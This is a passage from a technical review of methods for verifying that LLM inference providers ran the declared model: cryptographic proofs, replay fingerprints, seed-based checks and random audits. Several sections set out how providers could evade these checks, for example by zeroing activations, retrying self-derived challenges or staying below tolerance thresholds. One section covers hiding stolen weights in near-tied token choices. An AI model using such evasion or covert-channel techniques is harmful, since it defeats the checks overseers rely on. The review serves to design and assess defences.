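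Range checks and non-linear functions both use a lookup argument, which proves that every value in a long list appears in a fixed table. Sable uses a method called LogUp. Suppose the list is 1, 3, 3 and the table holds the numbers from 0 to 7. The provider commits to how often each table entry occurs, and the verifier picks a random number Z. The sum over the list is

1/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3),

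and the sum over the table, with each entry weighted by its count, must be the same. If the list contained 94, the term 1/(Z − 94) would have no counterpart in the table, and the two sums would differ for almost every Z. To handle a function such as the exponential, the table holds pairs of inputs and outputs.

The counts are numbers modulo p, so a false value that occurred exactly p times would count as zero and pass the check. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into 103 groups of at most 2³⁰ each. The provider must still process a fraction for every lookup and prove the sums with the layered protocol.

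To commit to a list of values, Sable encodes it with an error-correcting code, which doubles its length, and then hashes the result into a Merkle tree. Encoding takes longer than hashing. In the final phase of a proof for 16,384 tokens, encoding takes 298 milliseconds per layer, compared with 71 milliseconds for hashing the entries.

Memory limits the length of text that a provider can prove. At 16,384 tokens, the trace has about 6 × 10¹¹ committed values, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each, while the processor has 96 GB of memory. Sable therefore goes through the model layer by layer and recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them. It still needs 175 GiB of the host computer's memory at this length, and a 32,000-token sequence didn't fit. FlashProve also streams the weights through the processor in parts, and needs a host with about 290 GB of memory.

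Attention makes long texts slower to prove because every pair of tokens adds a score that the provider has to look up. Sable takes 1.57 times as long to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens as four sequences of 4,096. At the longer length, attention accounts for about half of the proving work but a much smaller share of the model's operations.

Some of the extra work comes from how the prover is implemented. Solberg's cost model, which he built before the prover, predicted that the 4,096-token proof would take 37.7 seconds, about 20 times as long as the inference. The real prover takes 2.45 times as long as predicted, partly because each layer involves thousands of small rounds that are too short to keep the processor busy. Recording the instructions for one layer and replaying them for the others had already cut a full proof from 133 to 106 seconds. Overheads of tens of times the inference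 therefore reflect current designs and may change.

A provider can also reduce its work by proving only randomly chosen layers or blocks, as in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

### Proving an integer model

The proving times don't include the work of changing the model. Floating-point results vary with the software and the batch, so Sable and FlashProve prove the computation of an integer version of the model. The provider has to serve that version for the proof to cover what customers receive.

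Solberg measured how converting a model to integers affects its accuracy. In the table below, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a standard text (lower is better), and agreement is the share of positions where the integer version and the 16-bit original have the same most likely next token. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | Perplexity | Agreement | MMLU, original → integer | GSM8K, original → integer |
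|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | +8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | +6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

An ordinary 8-bit floating-point version of these models raises perplexity by at most 0.7% and matches the original at about 95% of positions. The integer models lose more accuracy than this kind of compression, which providers already use, but they lose less than two percentage points on the benchmarks. *NANOZK* and DeepProve's developers report no significant loss of accuracy, but on much smaller models.

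A model's behaviour can change in ways that benchmark scores don't show. With Solberg's GSM8K prompt, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty, step-by-step style, while the integer version began 527 that way. An evaluation of the original model therefore does not fully apply to the integer version, which is the one the proof covers.

Proofs take longer to generate at higher precision. Solberg traced more than a third of the perplexity gap on Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit queries and keys in attention. Using 12 bits would close that part of the gap, but he estimates that it would multiply proving time by 1.3 at 4,096 tokens and by 1.68 at 16,384. On the Qwen3 models, however, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the gap without adding any work to the proof.

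Integer arithmetic can also slow down serving. Solberg's engine keeps up with an 8-bit floating-point version when it handles one request at a time. With 32 requests, it generates tokens at 79% of that version's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. A provider that wants to be able to prove any answer has to accept this slowdown on all of them, including those that nobody checks.

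Song objects that providers don't run integer substitutes, so an honest provider that serves a floating-point model may be unable to prove its own answers. Anthropic's tests support this. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Even a small error rate per token would be expected to produce this result. Solberg cites a 6.8% disagreement rate between FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original on one set of texts. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout.

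For closed models, failed proofs can also leak information. Whether the provider can produce a proof depends on the hidden activations, and Song argues that a customer who sees enough refusals learns something the proof was supposed to hide. A provider that serves the integer model avoids most such failures. Solberg ran his three models on 3.45 million tokens of real text and 160 deliberately strange sequences, and found no input for which the integer model is undefined. He concedes that an adversary who knows the weights could search for one.

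### When one proof costs less than many replays

A proof can be passed on, while a replay convinces only the party that runs it and those who trust that party. Suppose m parties each want to check the same answer. If all of them replay it, they spend mT. If the provider makes one proof at an overhead of k and each verification costs v, the total is kT + mv. The proof saves work overall when

m > k / (1 − v/T).

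For Sable, v is about 0.7% of T if a CPU core performs 10¹¹ operations per second. When one proof covers four sequences together, k is 45, and the proof takes less total work than replays if at least 46 parties would otherwise replay the answer.

This figure somewhat favours proofs, because a replay in one parallel pass is usually faster than the original generation. Solberg's engine takes about 1.3 seconds for such a pass at 4,096 tokens, so a 92.5-second proof takes as long as 71 replays. The break-even point therefore rises to 72 parties. If the provider declares an ordinary 8-bit floating-point model instead, a pass takes 0.46 seconds and the proof would take as long as about 200 replays, though the replays would have to tolerate small numerical differences.

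Prices shift the balance further. At the rental price Solberg uses, $2.50 per hour, the proof costs 6.4 cents and a replay about 0.09 cents. Assuming a CPU core costs five cents per hour, verification costs about 0.026 cents, or 29% of a replay, so the proof breaks even with replays when about 100 parties check the answer. Each party must also download 134.8 MiB, for a total of over 13 GiB for a single answer. Solberg plans to shrink the proof by proving that a verifier accepted it. He estimates that the hashing in this second proof would add only 6% to the provider's work, but he hasn't yet built the rest.

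In these formulas, m is the average number of replays that would actually take place per answer that gets a proof. Most answers have one customer, who will probably never check. If one answer in a hundred would otherwise be replayed once, attaching a proof to every answer takes thousands of times as much work as the replays. If the customer can wait, a provider can avoid most of this work by recording the inputs and seeds and making a proof only when somebody asks for it.

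The calculation also assumes that all m parties could replay the answer, which they can do only if the model is open and they have the hardware. With a closed model, the realistic alternative to a proof is a single replay by an auditor with access to the weights, which takes about T however many people rely on the result. At current overheads, a proof removes the need to trust that auditor but takes as much work as several dozen replays.

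## Replay experiments: what re-execution costs in practice

A verifier who replays an answer repeats all of the arithmetic, about T operations, but can finish much sooner than the provider did. Published estimates of the speed-up range from 3 to 100 times, varying mainly with how many customers the provider serves at once.

### One pass over the finished text

Decode fetches all the weights from memory again for every new token, while a verifier with the finished text can run prompt and answer through the model in a single prefill. Erdil's formula shows how large the gain can be. With p bytes per weight and a memory bandwidth of B, a provider that handles b requests together spends pN/(bB) seconds of processor time on each generated token while memory is the bottleneck. In a parallel pass, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and a token takes 2N/C seconds at an arithmetic speed of C. The ratio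 of the two is

s = pC / (2bB).

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads roughly 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second. With two bytes per weight, the ratio s of the provider's time per generated token to the verifier's is about 300/b, where b is the number of requests the provider serves together. The ratio is about 300 for a provider that serves one request at a time and about three for one that serves 100 together. In real systems, prefill runs below the processor's peak speed, which lowers s, and batching doesn't save the time needed to read each request's stored keys and values for attention, which raises s.

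Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) claim in *TOPLOC* that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generation. They take this figure from studies of serving systems, and the formula gives a similar figure for a provider that handles about three requests at once. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the throughput advantage of prefill at 3 to 10 times, and *DiFR* puts it at 3 to 5 times, which fits busier servers. Solberg's timings for Qwen2.5-32B cover most of this range. With a prompt and an answer of 2,048 tokens each, generating the answer takes 59 times as much processor time as replaying it if the server handles one request at a time, but only 4 times as much if it handles 32 together.

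### Where VeriLLM's 1% comes from

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, describe a network in which independent machines run a model and check one another's work. They put the cost of verification at about 1% of the cost of inference, and derive this from the equation

prompt tokens / (prompt tokens + output tokens) = 0.01.

This holds only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. In their own speed test, with 512 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens, the left side is 0.8. The fraction also isn't the cost of a replay, because a replay processes the output tokens as well. With P prompt tokens, O output tokens and the ratio s from above, a better estimate is

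replay time / original time = (P + O) / (P + sO).

For the test's 512 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens, this gives 1.6% if s is 300 and 36% if s is 10. Ordinary requests have even longer prompts relative to their answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites averages of about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 output tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. If s is 10, replaying such a request would take about half as long as serving it.

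In *VeriLLM*, Wang and colleagues report that inference with a 7-billion-weight model took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifiers' prefill took 33, or 2.6% as long. Inference took about 10 milliseconds per output token, roughly the time needed to read 15 GB of weights once, so the server was probably handling a single request. The 33 milliseconds are elapsed time, and the network splits the model into segments that verifiers check all at once, whereas inference passes through them one after another. With three segments, the verifiers' total processor time would be about 99 milliseconds, or 8% of the inference time, and more if several verifiers check each segment. The paper also gives figures of 3.5%, which includes 15 milliseconds for recording the result on a blockchain, and 0.78%, which doesn't follow from these timings.

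### Why honest replays disagree

Computers round floating-point numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor splits the long sums in a matrix product into parts and adds these in an order that depends on both its circuits and its kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation. The software picks a kernel based on the matrices' shapes, which change with the number of requests in the batch. Prefill and decode also use different shapes, so a parallel replay usually differs slightly from the original even on the same machine.

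These differences can change the text. *DiFR* cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), who ran the same input through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and all later tokens then depend on a different text. A verifier avoids this by feeding in the provider's tokens instead of generating its own, so a disagreement at one position doesn't carry over to the next.

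Cankaya repeated runs under controlled conditions to find the sources of variation. Results were bit-for-bit identical when the processor type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among processors stayed the same. Switching to another processor generation or making a major update to the software libraries changed the results. Adding requests to the batch usually changed them too, though the content of those requests never mattered. In prefill, adding requests had no effect above about 4,000 tokens. The only random variation came from kernels that let parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Among the tested models, this affected only some with weights stored as integers.

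### Accepting small differences

TOPLOC has the provider record fingerprints of the activations after the last layer. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations, which rounding affects less than small ones. It stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through their positions and values. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The verifier replays the text, finds its own 128 largest activations and compares them with the polynomial's values. It accepts if the differences are below fixed thresholds.

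Ong and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 10 billion weights, and also used Llama-3.1-70B in the tests with substituted models. Across 2,000 prompts, with 2,048 tokens generated for each, the method accepted every honest answer and rejected every answer from another model. It also rejected every answer computed with 16-bit numbers instead of the declared 32-bit ones, and every answer produced with a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement. Honest answers passed even when the provider and verifier used different GPUs or attention kernels.

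With zero errors in 2,000 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. Ong and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the errors from their kernel and precision tests, so the perfect scores on those tests are less informative than the perfect scores on substituted models. In preliminary experiments, they found only a small gap between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect to separate the two reliably only if the provider and verifier use the same kind of hardware and attention software. This limitation is serious because serving a model at 8 bits is an obvious way for a provider to save money.

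Tolerance also creates a risk for honest providers. A customer could search for prompts that amplify rounding errors until an honest provider's answer fails the check, and a network that fines providers for failures would then fine an honest one.

### Sharing the random seed

*DiFR* describes a check that uses only the output tokens. It relies on the way in which vLLM and many other serving programs sample. For each possible token i, the program computes

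zᵢ = ℓᵢ + τgᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is random noise generated from the seed, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is. The token with the highest z comes next. A verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise, so only small differences in the scores remain. If the provider returned token c, the verifier computes

δ = (highest z) − z_c.

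Suppose the verifier computes scores of 7.31 for "large" and 7.30 for "big", and the provider returned "big". The gap, δ, of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 2 would be hard to explain that way. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens per configuration, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and verifiers. Small manipulations are hard to spot because they often leave over 95% of tokens unchanged too. *DiFR* measures how well honest and altered outputs can be separated by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, using only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. Detection of weights compressed to 4 bits reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting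 8-bit storage of attention's keys and values took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from different processors. Two changes could then no longer be distinguished from normal variation: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a simulated bug that picked one of the two top tokens at random 1% of the time. With identical hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both. For the same model, honest runs in another program, Hugging Face Transformers, differed from the reference about as much as runs with 8-bit keys and values did, so the main analysis excludes the Transformers runs. How much variation counts as honest therefore depends partly on what the provider has declared, and more cheating goes undetected when the declaration is looser.

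Sharing the seed adds nothing to the provider's computation. Without the seed, a verifier can measure how likely the declared model was to produce each token, but this test needs 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some manipulations. A provider can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average likelihood matches the expected value. The seed-based test still detected the compressed model under this attack.

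A second method in *DiFR* compares activations. The provider and verifier multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving distances. Two to four tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. On matching hardware, the verifier can detect 8-bit keys and values if the provider sends less than half a byte per token. But when Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on an A100 and is checked on an H200, near-perfect detection takes 30 bytes per token, compared with 54 for TOPLOC.

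### Reproducing every bit

If rounding follows fixed rules, a verifier with enough information can reproduce it exactly, so the comparison needs no tolerance. Cankaya lists what the provider has to record: the type of processor, the exact weights, how the model is divided among processors, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Most of this rarely changes, but the batch size adds one integer per step. If the provider mixes prefill and decode in one batch, it also has to record the length and phase of each request. The provider can then publish a hash of one list of activations from the end of the computation. Any difference in rounding is likely to change the hash, so the check is pass or fail.

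Alternatively, the provider can use kernels whose results don't depend on the batch. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early version of these kernels, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for those in its V4 models.

Exact replay loses much of the speed of a parallel pass. Because prefill and decode round differently, a verifier using ordinary kernels has to repeat the decode steps in batches of the recorded size. Even if it fills each batch with other answers it wants to check, it needs about as much processor time as the provider did. For mixture-of-experts models, the verifier may also need the other requests from the original batch, which may belong to other customers. *DiFR* notes that when each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, those requests can affect which expert a token reaches.

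The verifier doesn't need the provider's type of processor, because software can imitate its rounding. Cankaya's emulator, which runs on an ordinary processor, matched all 71 million intermediate values of an attention block of Qwen3-4B at 4,000 tokens. It also reproduced an A100's run of the complete model for short inputs. It can't yet reproduce some proprietary kernels on the H100, and in one test with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one matrix product differed. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces a graphics processor's matrix products exactly on an ordinary processor.

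Emulation is slow. Running a 6,000-token sequence through a model with 100 billion active weights takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. At the speed Cankaya assumes for a large server processor, this would take 74 seconds. Imitating the rounding multiplies the time by at least 10, to over 12 minutes.

| Method | Models | Changes tested | Tokens needed | Errors and detection | Added serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
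| Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC | Llama-3.1-8B, INTELLECT-1, Gemma-2-9B | Other model, hidden prompt, 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | One fingerprint per 32 tokens; answers of up to 2,048 | No false alarms or misses | 258 bytes per 32 tokens |
| *DiFR*, tokens and seed | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4-bit weights, 8-bit keys and values, temperature, seed, sampling bug | 300 for 4-bit weights; 1,000–5,000 for 8-bit keys and values | AUC near 1 at up to 1% false alarms; misses the smallest changes on Qwen3-30B-A3B across processors | None, but the provider must share the seed |
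| *DiFR*, activations | Same | 4-bit weights, 8-bit keys and values | 2–4 for 4-bit weights; up to 20 for 8-bit keys and values | AUC near 1 at up to 1% false alarms | Under 0.5 to 30 bytes per token |
| Cankaya, exact replay | Qwen, Mistral, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models; emulator on Qwen3-4B | Processor, software, number format, batch size | No minimum | Repeated runs identical, except with some integer formats; no detection rates | About one integer per step |

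### Consistent with the model, or generated by it

A matching activation fingerprint shows that someone ran the declared model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a provider can take any text, run the declared model over it afterwards, and send the resulting fingerprints. These will match the verifier's, because the verifier also runs the model over the existing text. In the equation y = F(W, x, r), the fingerprint ties the activations to W, x and y, but doesn't establish that y follows from the seed r.

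A provider could use this to save money by letting a small model write the answers. *DiFR* argues that activation fingerprints remove the incentive, because the cheater must still pay to run the correct model. The cheater does have to perform as many operations, but they take less hardware time because it can use the same fast parallel pass as the verifier. With Solberg's timings for 32 simultaneous requests, the cheater would save up to three quarters of the processor time, minus whatever the small model uses. This fraud becomes more profitable as replay gets faster relative to generation.

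Checking the tokens as well as the activations closes most of this gap. If the provider must always choose the most likely token, the verifier can compare each output token with the declared model's most likely token. Wang and colleagues include this kind of check. For random sampling, the verifier needs the seed, and the provider must not be able to choose it freely. Sable's hashed seeds meet this condition.

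Even with a shared seed, a check that tolerates rounding differences lets the provider choose between two nearly tied tokens. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who controls a server and uses such choices to steal the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their seed-based check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate for this result as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻²% in another, a hundredfold difference. Exact replay with a fixed seed would remove the attacker's choice of tokens, because only one output would pass.

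The tolerant checks therefore show only that an output, or a batch of outputs, falls within the variation the verifier accepts, which is a weaker claim than y = F(W, x, r). For the seed-based check, a batch often contains thousands of tokens, so a provider that alters one short reply in it may escape notice. The thresholds come from honest runs and a short list of known manipulations, so the measured detection rates may not hold against a provider that designs its changes to stay just below the thresholds.

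### Who can replay

Replay requires the weights, the complete context and, for sampled answers, the seed and sampling settings, so customers of closed models cannot do it. The provider can replay its own traffic to find bugs or intrusions, and an outside auditor can do the same with access to the weights and the customers' prompts.

Customers of open models can download the weights, rent the hardware, and replay only a sample of their requests to limit the cost. If the provider doesn't share seeds, customers can set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token. *DiFR* used temperature-zero requests to check several commercial providers of Llama-3.1-8B. This method works well for finding honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the declared model only for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

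## Checking a random part of the work, or letting two providers dispute

A customer who replays only some requests has to decide how many. Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model on a fraction f of its requests, and a replay always exposes a substitution. A randomly chosen request then passes with probability 1 − f, and k of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. To keep this miss probability below d, the verifier needs

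k ≥ ln(1/d) / −ln(1 − f),

which is about ln(1/d)/f when f is small. With f and d both at 1%, this comes to 459 replays. The number of requests that the provider has served doesn't appear in the formula. If it has served a million, the verifier does 0.046% of the original work, and it would do no more for a billion.

Rarer substitutions take more replays to detect, 4,603 if f is 0.1%. If exactly one of a million answers is false, a sample of 459 has a 0.046% chance of including it, and a 99% chance of catching it requires replaying 990,000 requests. A clean sample therefore supports a claim about how common false answers are, but it does not verify any particular answer outside the sample.

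The verifier must draw the sample after the provider has committed to its answers. A provider that keeps a log for an auditor can publish a Merkle root of each day's log before the auditor picks requests from it. The provider could still leave false answers out of the log, so customers need a way to check that their own requests are in it.

The figure of 459 also assumes that honest answers always pass, as they do with bit-exact replay. The thresholds in *DiFR* flag up to 1% of honest batches, and at that rate an honest provider would fail four or five of 459 checks. The verifier would then have to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, which takes roughly 3,000 checks to keep false positives and false negatives each near 1%.

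### When the threat of a check is enough

A verifier doesn't have to catch most false answers if the penalty makes cheating unprofitable. Let g be the provider's gain from a false answer that goes unnoticed, S its loss when the verifier catches one, and p the probability that the verifier does. A false answer earns the provider (1 − p)g − pS on average, which is negative when

p > g / (g + S).

*Seal, Then Sample* states the condition as apF > g, where a is the share of requests that the verifier audits, p is the chance that an audit exposes the fraud, and F is the penalty. The two conditions agree if F includes the forfeited gain.

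If a substitution saves the provider 0.4 cents and being caught costs it $40, the verifier only has to catch one false answer in 10,000 to deter it. But if the provider can earn $10,000 by altering one answer, perhaps a recommendation to trade, the same penalty deters it only when the chance of catching the false answer is above 99.6%. Random checks are therefore much better at deterring routine cost-cutting than attacks on a valuable answer. Somebody must also be able to collect the penalty, including from a provider that stops responding when it sees an unfavourable challenge.

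Customers may pay others to do the replays, but these verifiers also have a reason to cheat. If almost every answer is correct, a verifier can report "correct" every time without running anything and rarely be wrong. Suppose a replay costs c and the verifier earns a bonus B for each fraud it exposes. Checking is then profitable only if qB > c, where q is the share of false answers. With a bonus of 100c, verifiers lose money by checking when q is below 1%. If checks deter enough fraud to push q below that level, verifiers no longer have a financial reason to check, and cheating becomes profitable again.

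A client can counter this by planting false answers and fining verifiers that approve them. If a check costs c, 2% of the answers are plants, and the fine is 100c, skipping a check costs 2c on average. The plants have to look like real answers, because a verifier that can easily recognize them will skip checking the rest.

### Following random paths through the network

Replaying a sample of requests in full leaves the other answers unchecked. If the provider helps, a verifier can instead check a small part of the computation behind every answer. In the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the provider runs the model, records every activation and sends a Merkle root of this trace with the answer. The verifier picks a random neuron, the unit that computes a single activation, in the last layer. The provider opens that activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect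 them. The verifier recomputes the neuron, then picks one of its inputs at random and repeats the check there, working back to the prompt.

Checking isolated neurons works less well than checking a path through the network. Anchuri and colleagues found that different models often have similar activations in early layers, so a random check there is likely to pass even if the final output is wrong. A path always includes late layers, and it ends at the input, the one layer a cheater can't alter.

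The provider's extra work is small. Committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM on the same machine. The trace has 64 rows per layer, so the text was probably short. The graphics processor used in the test needs roughly 15 milliseconds to read the model's weights once, so the commitment adds at most about 40% to the time of such a run.

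The security argument relies on experiments. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 sequences, measuring how far the chat model's weights were from reproducing the base model's activations. The average discrepancy rose from about 0.01 in the first of the 32 blocks to 0.27 in the last, and the test distinguished the two models on every path. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting activations step by step until the output matched. The smallest discrepancy across about 3.5 million paths was 0.373. A different attack, which works backwards from the output by inverting the weight matrices, succeeded on a small network with one type of activation function and failed with another. A quantized copy of the declared model would be a harder test than the base model, because its activations should be closer to the original's.

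A provider that can fabricate the trace does much better by setting one neuron to a false value and computing everything else correctly, including the later layers that depend on it. Every other neuron is then consistent with its inputs. In a layer of N neurons, a random path meets the false one with probability 1/N, so a single path cannot guarantee a higher chance of detection. For a layer 4,096 wide, a 99% chance of detection takes about 19,000 paths. Those paths would visit 99% of the neurons in the layer, so the provider would have to send nearly all of its weights. The method is therefore useful mainly against a provider that runs another model and reports the trace unaltered.

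### Proving randomly chosen layers

*Seal, Then Sample* checks larger pieces of the model with a stronger method, cryptographic proof. It divides the model into about two chunks per layer, which makes 47 for TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and 163 for Llama-2-70B. The provider first commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks, which the paper calls sealing. The verifier then picks some chunks at random, and the provider produces a proof for each. The provider also always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the committed activations to the prompt and the answer.

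If the verifier samples s of the M chunks in the draw and b of the M are false, it misses every false chunk with a probability of about (1 − b/M)ˢ. This is the formula for sampling requests, with b/M in place of f. A provider that runs another model throughout makes nearly every chunk false, so even one sample would expose it. A single false chunk is much harder to find. In the experiment with Llama-2-70B, the verifier sampled three of 161 chunks, so it would detect a single false chunk with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. If the provider repeated the same fraud, 160 independent audits would catch it at least once with 95% probability. One audit per answer deters this fraud only if the penalty is at least about 54 times the gain, or 537 times if the verifier audits only one answer in ten.

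A better proof for each chunk wouldn't help, because the sample can still miss a false chunk. Kilian's protocol avoids this problem by encoding the trace, but encoding is a large part of what makes full proofs slow. On TinyLlama, sealing the trace and proving seven of the 47 chunks (15%) took 277 seconds, or 22% of the 1,256 seconds for all 47.

The challenge must come from outside, after the provider has sealed its trace. With a Fiat-Shamir challenge, which the provider derives from its own sealed trace, it can fabricate a boundary and retry in private until the sample misses the false chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2. In the Llama-2-70B setting, a cheater would need only 1.04 attempts on average to hide one false boundary, which spoils the chunks on both sides of it. The provider must also be unable to submit several sealed traces for the same answer and choose among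 them later.

The 70-billion-weight run also covered a context of only eight tokens. Its proving time of 1,259 seconds excludes the integer inference, which took 13.5 hours in an unoptimized program. TrueOpen, the company behind the work, has a commercial interest in the protocol, which it plans to use in its own inference network.

### Why one design lets half the computation be wrong

Song's FlashProve-Next checks small samples from every response but explicitly limits what it is meant to catch. The provider runs its usual floating-point model and records the inputs and outputs of each block, such as one matrix product. The provider later proves that a random selection of blocks is correct to within rounding error, and blocks that need more computation are more likely to be selected. The proof compares each selected block with a reference calculation on the provider's own inputs to that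 block, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

The guarantee applies only if false parts of the computation make up at least a share σ of the total compute, or if at least a share ρ of the generated tokens breaks the sampling rule. Both thresholds are 0.5 by default, so a provider can skip just under half of the work or replace just under half of the tokens in every response, and its proofs will still pass.

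The thresholds determine the number of samples. If half of the blocks are false, k samples miss them all with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Song allows for a cheater that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants a total error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, which takes 105 samples, because 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. With this many samples, repeated attempts no longer help, even without an outside challenge. The proof draws 105 samples from each of the work on the prompt, the work on the answer and the choice of tokens, or 315 in total. If it sampled all the work as one pool, false work in a 500-token answer would be harder to detect after a 10,000-token prompt, because computing the whole answer with a cheaper model would make only about 5% of the total false.

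| Threshold | Samples | Proving work relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song accepts the loose default because the usual ways to save money affect most of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block false, and quantizing all the weight matrices made 68% of the individual blocks false in a test. A provider that mixed in a second model for 49% of the tokens would need to keep both models in memory and would save less than half the cost. A lower threshold would catch that provider but require more proving work on every response.

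That reasoning applies more to the customer's bill than to the content of the answer. A provider that has run the full computation could still reverse a recommendation by changing one word, and Song explicitly excludes small changes of this kind.

A provider could also save a lot of computation while making only a small share of it false. A matrix product with an input of zeros is correct if the output is zero, so the provider could skip half the layers and record zeros for them. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, this saved 38% of the computation, but only about 0.01% counted as false when each block was checked separately. Song therefore counts a block as false if certain steps it depends on, up to a few layers back, are false.

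This doesn't stop a provider from zeroing the prompt's activations from an early layer onwards. Song estimates that, in an 80-layer model, this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% counted as false. Nobody has measured how much it would harm the answers. Song excludes this attack as too exotic because its only purpose is to satisfy the proof. The exclusion may be reasonable for providers that cut corners without thinking about the proof, but an attacker who has read the paper has no reason to avoid the attack.

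The tolerance for rounding is another weak point. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations in each layer steer a network's final result. The output may therefore be wrong even if every layer is within the check's tolerance.

So far, sampling hasn't made these proofs fast. Song's proof for Qwen3-0.6B, with 153 samples, took 450 seconds on one graphics processor, while Sable's full proof for a model about 50 times larger took 92.5 seconds. But Song's system hides the weights and works with unmodified serving, which Sable doesn't do, and it doesn't need more samples for larger models.

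### Hidden test tokens and selected layers

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes a spot check for customers who already hide their prompts from the provider, for example by splitting the computation between parties that see only encrypted data. The customer inserts a few test tokens, typically three, at random positions in the prompt and sets the attention rules so that the test tokens attend only to one another, which leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. The provider returns the scores at every position, and the customer compares the test tokens' scores with those a trusted party computed in advance.

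Because the provider can't read the prompt, it doesn't know which three tokens are tests. In a prompt of 100 tokens, it would guess all three positions about once in 177,000 attempts. The scores also distinguish models well. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's distance measure, while a single step of fine-tuning changed the scores by at least 471.

A provider that uses the right model but skips some tokens is more likely to pass the check. If it skips one of the 103, it passes with probability 100/103, or 97%, but saves almost nothing. If it skips half, it passes about one time in eight.

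Three extra tokens add 3% to a 100-token prompt and 0.3% to a 1,000-token prompt. These figures exclude the private inference, which is far slower than ordinary inference. A second protocol in the paper, run with one private inference method, was about 15 times faster than the leading proof system on a single pass through Llama-2-7B. A pass 15 times faster than zkLLM's would still take tens of seconds. The model's weights must also be public, and the customer must trust whoever computed the stored scores.

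*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the commitment to the activations but replaces the Merkle tree, which treats the trace as one long list, with a polynomial in several variables. This polynomial follows the arrangement of the activations in layers and tokens, and is faster to compute than a polynomial in one variable. The verifier then challenges the layers that a scoring method ranks as most important for the output. For LLaMA2, the paper reports that the scheme takes the provider 0.97% of the inference time and the verifier 0.12%, and improves detection of targeted attacks by up to 48% over the best earlier method.

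The method needs a trusted party to generate public parameters from a secret and never reveal that secret. The commitment stops the provider from changing an activation later, but it doesn't show that the provider computed the activation correctly. Whether the verifier catches an incorrect activation depends on which layers it challenges, and a provider that can predict the choice could compute only those layers honestly.

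| Method and model | Provider's extra work | Verifier's work | What is likely to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
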